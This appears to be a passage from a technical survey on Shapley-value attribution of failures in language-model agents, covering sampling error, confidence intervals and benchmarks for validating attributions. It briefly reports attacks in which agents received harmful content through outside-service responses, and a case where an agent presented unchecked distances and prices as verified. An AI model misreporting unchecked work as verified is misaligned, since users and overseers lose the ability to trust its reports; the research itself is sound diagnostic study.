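Tang and colleagues compared permutation sampling with exact Shapley values in small versions of their simulated economy and market, with four agents and five time steps. Each version has 20 actions, few enough to evaluate all 1,048,576 coalitions. They measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact contributions, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional to each other. The table shows the range of average similarities across five language models.

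| Random orders | Coalition evaluations | Economy | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.931–0.976 | 0.663–0.969 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.972–0.986 | 0.950–0.996 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.991–0.997 | 0.995–0.999 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.995–0.999 | 0.999–1.000 |

With 1,000 orders, the number used in the paper's main experiments, the similarity was above 0.99 in every case, and the estimate took about 2% of the computation needed for the exact calculation.

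A similarity of 0.99 still allows an error about 14% as long as the vector of contributions, and a few large contributions can keep the similarity high even if the smaller ones are in the wrong order. For the economy, ten times as many orders should reduce the distance from 1 to about a tenth, but with GPT-4o mini it only fell from 0.009 to 0.005. The paper doesn't explain this, but randomness in the simulation may also have affected the values treated as exact.

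The result doesn't carry over directly to a language-model agent that decides again in each re-run. Tang and colleagues force or replace every action, so their table mainly shows the error from sampling orders. For a 20-event run that passes about half the time, 1,000 orders with K = 1 would leave a standard error of about 0.022 per event from the agent's randomness alone. That is about half the average contribution, which would be 0.046 if the total effect were 0.91. Their main experiments involve hundreds of actions instead of 20, and they did not compare the estimates from those experiments with exact values.

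### SkillShapley: choosing the next coalition

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, estimate Shapley values where every evaluation requires running a language-model agent. Their players are the steps of a skill, a written set of instructions for a type of task. To evaluate a coalition, they delete the other steps from the instructions and measure how often the agent succeeds. The Shapley values therefore measure how useful each step is across new runs, rather than explaining one recorded failure. This approach also avoids the problem of keeping an event after a run has changed course.

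Their method stores the result of every version of the instructions it has tried, which they call a configuration. Any two stored configurations that differ by a single step give a marginal contribution for that step. The method works as follows:

1. Test the instructions with no steps, with all steps, with each step alone, and with each step missing.
2. Add configurations that differ by one step from many of those already stored, until the priorities for further sampling settle down.
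3. Group the marginal contributions by step and by the number of other steps present. Choose the next configuration where it adds comparisons to groups with few results or widely varying ones, with extra weight for neighbours that often fail.
4. Stop when further configurations no longer reduce the uncertainty, or after 3n² configurations.
5. Average within each group, and then over the groups for each step.

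In a test with ten steps, 99 configurations gave 206 comparisons, while permutation sampling gave 130, including 15 repeats, from the same number of configurations. The gain in information is smaller than the gain in comparisons, because all 206 come from the same 99 success rates and at most 98 of the differences can be independent.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps, and also ran every possible configuration of each skill (512, 1,024 and 2,048 respectively). In their plots, the method has a lower error than several versions of permutation sampling at small budgets. But for skills this short, the limit of 3n² allows a sizeable share of all configurations to be run, with 243 for nine steps (almost half) and 363 for eleven steps (18%).

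Liu and colleagues also state that the method is biased at limited budgets. By design, it targets configurations next to large or variable effects, so the averages within a group don't represent all the coalitions in that group. If a group has no results, the method uses the average for other steps at the same coalition size. They recommend the estimates for ranking steps, where a moderate bias may do little harm.

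To check that the exact Shapley values were meaningful, they removed the highest-ranked steps and found that success fell faster than when they used simpler rankings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test averages over the configurations without those steps, which were already used to compute the Shapley values. They also found that simpler scores often tied, but ties were likely because each configuration had only four possible success rates.

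Liu and colleagues tested each configuration on just three benchmark instances. Their reference values are exact for the results they recorded, but those results may be noisy. They set the temperature to 0, which reduces the randomness but may not remove it. In the worst case, where each run is an independent coin toss, the calculated contribution of one of ten steps would have a standard error of 0.062. For comparison, the contributions they print as examples of a high-value and a low-value step are 0.1155 and −0.0194.

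For any one step, 86% of the variance in its estimated contribution comes from four configurations: no steps, all steps, that step alone, and all steps except that one. Across all ten steps, there are 22 such configurations. Running each of these 30 times instead of three would add only 19% to the total number of runs but cut the standard error from 0.062 to 0.026.

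## Confidence intervals for Shapley contributions

Suppose an analyst estimates that the misread order (event A) contributed 0.45 to the wrong refund. The estimate can be off because the analyst restored the events in only some of the possible sequences, because the agent made random choices in every re-run, or because the score labelled some runs wrongly. A confidence interval can account for the first two sources of error, but not for a systematic error in the score.

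The table shows what the usual intervals cover. The last column is for the case where the analyst stores each coalition's result and reuses it whenever that coalition comes up again.

| Source of error | Every coalition run | Sampled orders, fresh re-runs | Sampled orders, stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of orders | Does not arise | Covered | Covered |
| Randomness of re-runs | Covered | Covered | Missed |
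| Random mistakes by a judge | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Bias of a judge | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Faulty restoration | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Poor choice of replacement | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Suppose a judge passes 10% of the bad runs and fails 10% of the good ones, while the analyst counts the recorded run as a certain failure. The resulting bias lowers the estimated contributions of the misreading and the skipped policy check (event B) from 0.455 to about 0.40 each, and raises that of the harmless reply (event C) from 0 to 0.033. With enough re-runs, the interval for the reply will exclude its true value of zero.

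If the failure rate of every coalition is off by at most ε, no contribution can be off by more than 2ε. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) shows that the squared errors of the n contributions add up to at most 2/n times the sum of the squared errors of all the coalition values, which is a tighter limit when only a few coalitions are wrong. *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning* (2021) studies a shortcut in which a trained model predicts the values of some coalitions. The prediction errors add a term to the error bound that does not shrink as the number of orders grows.

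Faulty restoration is just as invisible. The restored copies that Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested agreed with each other but differed from the live run, so the variation between them did not reveal the error.

A confidence interval doesn't account for the choice of replacement, because a different replacement changes the quantity we are estimating. If the agent misreads such orders 90% of the time and skips the check 10% of the time, the misreading contributes 0.055 when the agent redraws the events and 0.5 when we substitute correct actions. An interval of ±0.01 around either number could be valid. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares several interventions on teams of agents and likewise concludes that an agent's importance depends on the intervention that defines it.

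### Running every coalition

With two events, we have only three coalitions to run, because keeping both events gives the recorded failure. A's contribution is

φ_A = ½ × [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ × [1 − v(B)]

We estimate each v by the share of K re-runs that fail, which has variance v(1 − v)/K. Halving a share divides its variance by four, and the variances of independent shares add up even where the formula subtracts one from another. Therefore

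Var(φ̂_A) = ¼ × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.7] / K = 0.1255/K

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which is ±0.22 for K = 10 (30 re-runs) and ±0.05 for K = 200 (600 re-runs).

The same reasoning works for any number of events. A contribution is a weighted sum of the coalition values, so its variance is

Var(φ̂ᵢ) = Σ c_S² × v(S)(1 − v(S)) / K

where c_S is the weight of v(S) in the Shapley formula, with a minus sign if S does not contain i. The sum leaves out the coalition of all events, whose value we take from the recorded run. Since we don't know v(S), we put in the observed share and divide by K − 1 instead of K, which corrects a slight underestimate. For eight events, ten re-runs of each of the 255 coalitions give an interval of at most about ±0.08.

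This formula assumes that the re-runs of different coalitions are independent. If they share random draws, we also need the covariances, which *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) includes in its more general formula.

The formula also breaks down when all the re-runs of a coalition end the same way, because it then estimates that coalition's variance as zero. If v(∅) = 0.09, ten re-runs of the empty coalition all succeed 39% of the time. We can instead combine Wilson intervals, extending Newcombe's method from a difference to a weighted sum. Suppose 3 of 10 re-runs fail when we keep only A, 3 of 10 when we keep only B, and none when we redraw both. The estimate for A is 0.50, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.68.

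### An interval across sampled orders

When there are too many coalitions to run, we sample random orders, each of which gives every event one credit. If an event's credits over M orders have standard deviation s, the normal interval for its contribution is

φ̂ᵢ ± 1.96 × s/√M

Shah reports this kind of interval. The credits vary both because the orders differ and because the agent behaves randomly. s captures both sources of variation, so we don't need to estimate them separately, even with a single re-run per coalition.

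For A in the refund case, 300 orders with K = 1 give an interval of about ±0.063. If we leave out the polite reply, the 300 orders take 600 re-runs, the same number that gave ±0.05 when we ran every coalition 200 times.

The interval is valid if the orders are independent of each other, each order has its own re-runs, and M is large enough for the average to follow a normal distribution. An order and its reverse are not independent, so we should average their two credits and count the pair as one observation. In the refund case, treating 100 pairs as 200 independent orders would make the interval about 11% too wide. If an event's two credits tend to be high or low together, the same mistake makes the interval too narrow.

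Reversal removes the variation between orders if no more than two events interact at a time, as *Shapley Values* (2025) also shows. Only re-run noise then remains.

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses orders in a way that suits this interval. It studies a robot controlled by a model that receives images, instructions and readings of the robot's position. For each task, it samples 128 orders and runs each coalition in an order once. All the runs in one order share a random seed, which makes the differences between them less noisy but also makes the credits within that order related. Different orders have different seeds, so they still count as independent observations. With 128 orders, the interval is no wider than about ±0.17 for any task.

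With few orders, the factor 1.96 is too small because s is uncertain. Student's t distribution corrects for this with a larger factor. For ten reversed pairs, the factor is 2.26, which makes the interval 15% wider. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) describes a bootstrap that redraws whole orders as the alternative to the normal formula. The bootstrap interval can reflect a lopsided distribution of credits, but it tends to be too narrow for very small samples, as it does for single events. Neither method can detect an effect that appears only in orders we did not draw.

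### Can we reuse the value of a coalition?

Shah re-runs a coalition every time it comes up, arguing that reusing the stored value would reduce the variance of the credits to zero and give false confidence. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) recommends storing every value, and argues that this "does not change the estimator at all" while avoiding many computationally intensive evaluations. That is true when a coalition has one fixed value, but the paper also recommends storing values when evaluating language models, where a second evaluation may give a different result.

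In the refund case, the interval can be misleading if we run each of the three coalitions once and reuse the results. Suppose the re-run that keeps only A happens to fail and the other two succeed. Restoring A then changes the outcome from success to failure whether an order restores it first or second, so A gets a credit of 1 in every order and B gets 0. The interval for A runs from 1 to 1, whether we use 200 orders or 200,000. This happens 19% of the time, and B gets all the blame in another 19%.

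The variance doesn't always disappear. If all three re-runs succeed, A gets 0 when we restore it first and 1 when we restore it second. With 200 sampled orders, the interval then runs from 0.43 to 0.57, which looks reasonably narrow even though the experiment has only three re-runs. If we sampled the orders in reversed pairs, as Shah does, every pair would average exactly 0.5 and the width would again be zero.

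Shah is therefore right about the naive interval, but there are sound ways to reuse results:

- If we have run every coalition, we can use the variance formula above, which counts each re-run only once.
- If we have run only some coalitions, we can add up the weight that each stored value received across all the sampled orders. Putting these weights into the same formula gives the re-run variance, to which we add s²/M for the choice of orders. The result is slightly too wide, because s also contains some re-run noise.
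- We can divide the budget into, say, ten batches that share no stored results, calculate the contributions in each batch, and use a t interval for the ten estimates.

The first two methods need at least two re-runs per coalition, since variance can't be estimated from a single outcome. The batch method works even with one. Reusing results in these ways can save re-runs without hiding noise, so Shah's rule is safe but stricter than necessary.

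### Bounds that hold for any number of orders

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object to the normal interval altogether because it is exact only as the number of orders goes to infinity. For a finite number, we can't calculate its error without knowing the distribution of the credits.

The objection matters most when an event rarely makes a difference. Suppose a failure needs 20 events together, and the agent never repeats any of them in a redraw. An event then gets a credit of 1 if we restore it last and 0 otherwise, so its contribution is 0.05. With 100 orders, the nominal 95% interval contains 0.05 only 88% of the time.

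Maleki and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the credits stay within a known range r. To keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, we need

M ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A single re-run scores 0 or 1, so credits lie between −1 and 1, and r = 2. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 4 × ln(40)/0.02, or about 740 orders. This guarantee covers one event. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) extends it to all n events by adding up each event's chance of a large error, which replaces 2/δ with 2n/δ. For 20 events, we need about 1,340 orders, or 26,800 re-runs. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) states the same joint bound for a method that explains image classifications.

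These bounds hold even when the credits are noisy, as long as r covers every value an observed credit can take. With one re-run per coalition, a credit can be −1 by chance even if no event can prevent the failure, so r = 1 would be too small.

Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the credits actually vary. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the observed variance as well. In the original version, which Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, the half-width of a two-sided interval is

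√(2s² × ln(4/δ)/M) + 7r × ln(4/δ)/(3(M − 1))

The second term accounts for not knowing the true variance. It shrinks faster than the first, so it matters less as M grows.

*Approximating the Shapley Value Using Stratified Empirical Bernstein Sampling* (Burgess and Chapman, 2021) derives such a bound for stratified sampling, which treats each position in the order separately. Their preprint, *Stratified Finite Empirical Bernstein Sampling* (Burgess and Chapman, 2019), gives the full formula. The next table applies this formula without stratification and shows roughly how many orders each method needs for ±0.1 at 95% confidence. The variance of an event's credit in a single order is 0.311 for the misreading and 0.0475 for an event that matters only when restored last of 20.

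| Interval | Misreading | Event that matters only last |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 | 19 |
| Chebyshev, true variance known | 620 | 95 |
| Hoeffding | 740 | 740 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 610 | 320 |
| Burgess and Chapman | 880 | 600 |

The normal interval needs far fewer orders, but 19 orders would be too few for a reliable interval for the second event. Maurer and Pontil's bound is a reasonable choice when the variance is small. The range term in Burgess and Chapman's formula shrinks no faster than the rest of the bound, so even with zero variance the bound is only about 22% narrower than Hoeffding's.

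The program uses the bound mainly to decide where to sample next. At each step, it takes the sample that would reduce the bound most. In four games with 15 players, its average error was lower than that of a method based on Hoeffding's bound, by 6 to 25% at the smallest sampling budget and by 85 to 96% at the largest.

The large improvements probably won't carry over to agents. Burgess and Chapman never drew the same sample twice, while the competing methods did. A repeated sample adds no information only if v has no noise. Their method also performed poorly in a test where almost all the values in one stratum were 0 and a few were 1, much like the credits of an event that rarely matters. It also needs at least two samples in every stratum before it can start, or 800 credits for 20 events.

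A bound used to guide sampling doesn't have to be a valid confidence interval. The preprint uses a 50% confidence level for this purpose, and the 2021 paper suggests that an underestimate of the range may work well too. An analyst who uses either approach has to calculate the reported interval separately.

### When every credit is zero

In the example with 20 events, an event has a 36% chance of never coming last in 20 orders. All its credits are then 0, and the normal and bootstrap intervals both run from 0 to 0, although the event is as necessary as any other.

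When all M sampled orders give zero credit, we can calculate a limit on the contribution from M alone. If the probability of a nonzero credit were q, we would see M zeros in a row with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. For M = 20, this falls below 5% once q exceeds 0.14. Each credit is between −1 and 1, so at 95% confidence the contribution lies between −0.14 and 0.14. For larger M, the limit is roughly 3/M, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 300 independent orders, all with zero credit.

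### Stopping when the result looks clear

Checking the interval after every batch of re-runs and stopping as soon as it excludes zero can save compute, but each check is another chance for a false positive. If an event has no effect and we check a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, the interval excludes zero at least once about 19% of the time.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value, so we can stop sampling whenever we like. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) constructs them for Shapley values. In its example, seven people share the cost of a journey, and 1,252 of the 5,040 possible orders are enough to establish with high confidence who has the largest share. The costs are fixed, so running through all 5,040 orders would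 remove the uncertainty. An agent's re-runs would still be noisy after every order had been tried, so we would need a version for independent draws with replacement.

A simpler method is to estimate s from a small pilot, choose M, and then base the interval on M new orders. Using new orders also helps with adaptive sampling. Liu and colleagues, for example, sample more where the observed effects vary widely or are still few. This biases their estimates, so an interval built from their standard errors could be narrow but centred on the wrong value. Running a fixed number of new random orders after their program, and using only those for the interval, would give a valid interval.

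### Intervals for all events together

A report on 20 events usually contains 20 intervals. To be 95% confident that they are all correct, we can calculate each at 99.75%, using the same correction as for 20 tests. The factor then rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and keeping the same width requires 2.4 times as many orders.

This correction doesn't account for the fact that all the credits in an order come from the same re-runs, but a bootstrap can. For each bootstrap sample, we redraw whole orders, divide each event's change in estimated contribution by its standard error, and record the largest absolute value among the 20 events. The 95th percentile of these values replaces 3.02. It is usually somewhat smaller, though with few orders the bootstrap tends to make it too small.

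### Comparing and ranking events

To claim that one event contributed more than another, we need an interval for the difference. Suppose we run every coalition in the two-event refund case. Then

φ̂_A − φ̂_B = v̂(A) − v̂(B)

which has variance 0.42/K. If we treated the two contributions as independent and added their variances, we would get only 0.251/K. The estimates have a correlation of −0.67, because a chance failure in a re-run that keeps only A moves credit from B to A. With the wrong variance, we would find a difference between these two equal contributions about 13% of the time instead of 5%.

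When orders are sampled, the easiest solution is to subtract B's credit from A's in each order and calculate an interval for the average difference. This automatically accounts for the correlation between the two credits. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) solves the same problem for regression models by deriving the joint distribution of all the Shapley values and a test for the difference between any two.

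If we chose a pair of estimates in advance and their 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between them is significant at the 5% level, whatever their correlation. The difference may also be significant when the intervals overlap.

Ranking 20 events involves 190 pairwise comparisons. *SHAP@k* (2023) identifies the k most important features of a model's input using an interval for each feature. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) gives tests for the highest observed ranks, or for the set of top events, at a chosen error rate. It also describes procedures that keep sampling until the top set is stable. Its guarantees depend on normal or large-sample approximations, so the warnings about rare effects apply too.

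Sampling until the ranking is clear can be a mistake in failure attribution, because two events may contribute exactly the same amount, and then no number of re-runs can correctly rank one above the other. The analyst should decide in advance on a budget for re-runs and a difference too small to matter, and report events as tied if the data can't separate them.

Selecting the top event also inflates the estimate of its contribution. With K = 10, the larger of the two estimates in the refund case averages about 0.54, although both true values are 0.455. If the size of that contribution matters, we can use half of the re-runs to select the event and the other half to estimate its contribution.

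### From one run to many tasks

All these intervals are for contributions to one recorded failure. A developer may want to know how much misreadings contribute to failures across all the shop's requests. Re-running the same failure more times won't show this, because other failures may have different causes.

Suppose we analyse one failure from each of 20 tasks. The true contribution of the misreading varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The standard error of the average is

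√((0.2² + 0.1²)/20) = 0.050

Quadrupling the re-runs per failure would only reduce it to 0.046, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 0.035. The variation between the 20 estimates already includes the re-run noise, so a t interval for their average covers both.

If we have several failures from each task, they are not independent, because the same request tends to cause the same errors. With m failures per task and a correlation of ρ between failures of the same task, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

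1 + (m − 1)ρ

than it would be with independent failures. For 20 tasks with ten failures each and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 200 failures are worth about 36 independent ones. To account for this, we can average the contributions within each task first and treat the task averages as the observations, or use a bootstrap that redraws whole tasks. If some requests are more common than others, the averages also need weights.

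Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied logs, rather than re-runs, of successful attacks on agents in ActBench, a safety benchmark. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs, the agent had received the harmful content in a response from an outside service. Their 95% interval is 80.1 to 89.4%, but it would be 84.2 to 85.6% if the runs were independent. The wider interval corresponds to about 230 independent runs, close to the 266 task pairs they had labelled, so they seem to have allowed for runs being grouped by task pair. Even a correct interval can't explain why the percentage is high. The benchmark's builders had put the harmful content in a service response in 84.6% of those task pairs, so the figure mainly reflects how they built the benchmark.

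A rate measured over many cases can need a confidence interval even when the contributions in each case are exact. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) simulates payment agents that follow fixed rules, so repeating a run gives the same result. Sharma reports the division of each loss without an interval because it follows from an algebraic identity, but gives one for the share of cases in which the effects of separate faults are not additive (27.8%, interval 23.3 to 32.3%). Sharma notes that such rates describe the program that generated the cases, not real payment systems.

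A count over tasks is also uncertain because the result for each task is uncertain. Kim and Park report that the most important type of input changed between phases in 25 of 30 robot tasks. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, a Wilson interval for this share runs from 66% to 93%. However, noise alone can change which type of input appears most important in a phase, so an analyst should first check whether the top type in each phase differs clearly from the second.

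Rare failures need the most data. Liu and Li say that useful intervals on rare failures in production require 10,000 episodes or more. If 10 of 10,000 runs fail in a particular way, the Wilson interval for the failure rate still runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, even before we attribute any of those failures to an event.

### What to report

A reader can judge a set of Shapley contributions if the analyst gives:

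- the replacement for each event and the definition of failure
- the number of orders, whether they include reversed pairs, and the number of re-runs per coalition
- the estimate of v(∅), with its own interval
- the interval method, the confidence level, and whether the level applies to each event or to all of them together
- any reuse of stored results, and how the interval accounts for it
- the stopping rule, and whether the analyst chose it in advance
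- the judge's error rates, if a language model scored the runs
- an interval for the difference behind every claim that one event contributed more than another
- for claims about many tasks, the number of tasks and the number of failures from each

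## How attributions are checked, and what the checks found

A program can report a narrow interval around a wrong contribution, for example because it mixes up two events or restores the wrong state. To find such errors, we have to compare the program's results with something we know independently. For this, researchers have used artificial processes with known contributions, failures with labelled errors, repairs of the suspected step, and control interventions that should have no effect.

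### Artificial processes with known contributions

One of Shah's two artificial test processes has two necessary steps. It resembles our refund case, which had a misreading (event A), a skipped policy check (event B) and a polite reply (event C). The table compares the exact contributions for this process with Shah's estimates, which we saw earlier.

| | Estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| First necessary step | 0.44 | 0.455 |
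| Second necessary step | 0.45 | 0.455 |
| Irrelevant step | about 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.909 | 0.91 |

The sum matches best, but it is a weak test. Suppose the program restores n events in some order, and Sₖ contains the first k of them. The credits in that order add up to

[v(S₁) − v(∅)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(Sₙ) − v(Sₙ₋₁)] = v(Sₙ) − v(∅)

In this telescoping sum, every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Restoring every event gives the recorded failure, so v(Sₙ) = 1 and the sum depends only on v(∅). A sum of 0.909 therefore means that about 9.1% of re-runs failed when the software redrew every step, against an expected 9%. The sum would be the same however the program had divided the effect.

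For example, suppose a bug makes v(A) equal 0.8 instead of 0.3 in the refund case. The misreading then gets 0.705 and the skipped check 0.205, which still add to 0.91. Errors also cancel in Shah's result. Allowing for rounding, 0.44 and 0.45 add to at most 0.90, so the irrelevant step must have received between 0.01 and 0.03.

The separate contributions are a better test, and they are close to the exact values. But both necessary steps have the same exact value, so a program that divided the total equally between them would also pass. A harder test would have the agent make one error 90% of the time and the other 10%, which gives exact contributions of 0.055 and 0.855. A program that used Banzhaf weights instead of Shapley weights would also pass the current test, because the two values agree when only two events matter. A failure that needs three errors, none of which the agent ever repeats,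 would distinguish them, since each error then has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah validated the software only on these two synthetic models. This tests the arithmetic, but not whether the software can restore a real agent's state or what happens when a kept event no longer fits the changed run.

### Faults planted in working agents

We can plant a fault and know where it is, even though we can't calculate the exact contributions for a real agent. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) does this with agents that search for documents in several rounds. It changes the evidence or the search query in one round and lets the agent continue from the next. One kind of fault replaces the correct answer in a document with a wrong value, so the document still looks relevant. The record contains both values, so we can tell whether the agent copied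 the wrong value or made an unrelated error.

This distinction matters because a run with a planted fault can still fail for another reason. If an agent fails in 20% of continuations without the fault and 60% with it, up to a third of the failures with the fault might have happened anyway.

Agents also recover from many faults. *VERSE* (2026), which improves the software around an agent by testing changes to it, found that planted faults turned only 35.7% of runs into failures. The rate was 44 to 50% for faults in tool calls, logic and edits, and 6.7% for faults in the context. So when a run does fail, a later step may have missed a chance to prevent the failure, and part of the contribution may belong to that step.

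*VERSE* also planted two faults at once in 780 tests. Together they made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either fault alone. Their interaction could still be positive or negative. If runs never fail without a fault, it is positive when each fault alone makes 30% of runs fail, close to zero at 40%, and negative at 50%.

A pair of faults could test a Shapley program much better than a single fault. The failure rates with neither fault, each fault alone and both faults determine the exact contributions in a run that fails with both. An analyst could compare these contributions with the program's estimates when the program replaces a fault by removing it.

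### Benchmarks of labelled failures

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports original accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% for naming the marked step on the two parts of Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025. Shah's figure of 14% dates from the same period. In *RAFFLES*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025) later reached 51.6% and 27.6% with a method based on reasoning about the log. The general-purpose models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2026 perform about as well.

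Part of the early difficulty came from the prompts and the labels rather than from finding causes. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the handcrafted runs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' instructions. They also re-read the 29 failures on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. Nine of these runs contained several attempts with separate errors, five involved errors shared between agents, and seven had no clear error at the labelled step, with some runs counted more than once. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so its overall accuracy partly reflects the quality of the labels.

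Careful annotation reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people with software-engineering experience marked the earliest step worth correcting in each of 536 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 74% of the runs.

*Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, creates the errors instead. It repeats the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects a failure, which produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it repeats the beginning exactly because regenerating the whole run, as AgenTracer does, may also change the steps before the error.

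We know where each error is because it was inserted, but the way it was inserted can reveal it, as Xu and Gao's word-frequency classifier showed. The number of labels also overstates the amount of evidence, because several errors can follow the same beginning. *CatchBench* excludes the collection partly for this reason, since the released data don't identify which runs share a beginning.

Results on inserted errors may not carry over to natural failures. Xu and Gao compared a word-frequency classifier with GPT-4.1 on AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both types of failure. The table shows how often each method identified the right step.

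| | 108 inserted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The overall scores are identical only because of the proportion of inserted errors in the benchmark. Task type may explain some of the difference, since all the coding failures had inserted errors and most of the natural failures came from tasks with tools.

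A log can also leave out the cause. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines the software that passes an agent's call to a tool. This software caused 56 of the paper's 102 failures, for example by altering the call on the way. A language model that read the transcripts attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model. Re-running helps only if the intervention reaches the place where the call changed. Shah's method would miss such a change because the change happens within a single step.

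### One label for a shared failure

Even accurate labels of this kind can't be used to grade Shapley contributions. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows Who&When in defining the decisive error as the agent and step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Both errors in the refund case fit this definition, but only the misreading would be labeled, because it came first.

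Suppose a program correctly estimates a contribution of 0.455 for each error, with a little random noise. It ranks the misreading first about half the time, so it scores about 50%. Another program that always assigns 1 to the misreading and 0 to the skipped check would score 100%, although both contributions are wrong.

Correcting only the amount or only the account in the faulty payment doesn't prevent the failure, so neither error is decisive by this definition, although each contributed 0.245. A benchmark must either leave out this failure or give it an arbitrary label.

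*ReCast* (2026), which presents a method for ranking the steps of a run, discusses a real case of this kind. At step 7, the system can't verify its information automatically because it lacks a Google Maps key, and an agent suggests checking by hand. At step 8, another agent presents distances, dining options and menu prices as verified without doing the checks. The benchmark labels step 8 as the error, and that step is clearly wrong. But the missing key may have contributed too, and a method gets no credit for finding that out on a benchmark with only one label.

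In Aegis, a benchmark for teams of agents, the task is instead to identify the set of faulty agents. This allows for shared failures, but the scoring method must be chosen carefully. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A set also doesn't show how much each agent contributed. A benchmark would need the failure rates of different coalitions to measure that.

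### Repairing the suspected step

*DoVer* tests a suspected cause by changing it. It handles a failed run in four steps:

1. Divide the log into trials, each of which begins with a new plan.
2. Have a language model suggest which agent and step went wrong in each trial.
3. Turn the suggestion into an edit of the plan, or of an instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent.
4. Keep everything before the edit, let the system continue from there, and measure whether it succeeds or makes more progress.

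Ma and colleagues repaired 18% of failed trials on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, and 28% on GAIA. They repaired 49% with a different agent system on a set of mathematics problems. They could confirm or refute 30 to 60% of the suggested causes, depending on the tasks.

This test would confirm both errors in the refund case, but it can mislead in the faulty payment case. If we correct the amount and let the agent continue, it chooses the account again and gets it right 70% of the time. If we correct the account, the wrong amount is already in place and the run always fails. The test would therefore usually confirm the wrong amount and always refute the wrong account, although both contributed equally. This means a failed repair doesn't show that a step didn't contribute to the failure.

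A successful repair also doesn't prove that the original step was wrong. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, so one successful edit doesn't rule out other causes. A new plan can avoid a difficulty without correcting it. If an agent fails because it can't search within a web page, *DoVer*'s edits can't give it that ability, but a new plan might send it to a different website.

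Chance successes are the other problem, and Luan and colleagues tried to measure how common they are. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks at temperature 0 and collected the 536 failures. They then reran each failure three times from the beginning and three times with SymTrace, which plays back the recorded results up to a chosen step.

| | From the beginning | With SymTrace |
|---|---|---|
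| Same failure in a single repetition | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Same failure in all three repetitions | 41.4% | 52.4% |

A run that avoids the original failure can still fail in a new way. The 6.90% repair rate mentioned earlier is for the best method that restarted the whole task. That rate already allows up to three attempts per failure, so our estimate of 19% for three tries was too high.

Luan and colleagues then had the system correct a suspicious step, using a description of what had gone wrong there. One attempt repaired 108 of the failures (20.15%) instead of 37. This is good evidence that targeted repairs can do more than repeated attempts. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the system also received useful advice that might help at many steps, such as to stop repeating itself and do something that makes progress.

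*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests an explanation on new tasks instead. An explanation gives the wrong or missing action, where it occurred, the condition that triggered it and a correction. In one example, the agent calculates a total but stops before saving the required report. Each new task contains the same trigger and comes with a reference solution and a program to check the result. If the agent makes the same error again, this can show that it has a persistent weakness, which is useful to a developer, but not how much the error contributed to the original failure.

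### Placebos and wrong steps

A repair experiment needs controls to separate the effect of correcting a particular step from the effects of chance and general advice. In *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a diagnosing model names a suspected error, adds a message to correct it and re-runs the agent. It then uses the result to revise its diagnosis. This method located errors more accurately than the others that used the same diagnosing model on all four benchmarks in the comparison, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls.

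According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and colleagues also used placebo controls, which leave out the actual correction, and wrong-step controls, which intervene at a different step in the run. The controls ran at temperature 0.2 and the main re-runs at temperature 0, so temperature could explain part of any difference between their results.

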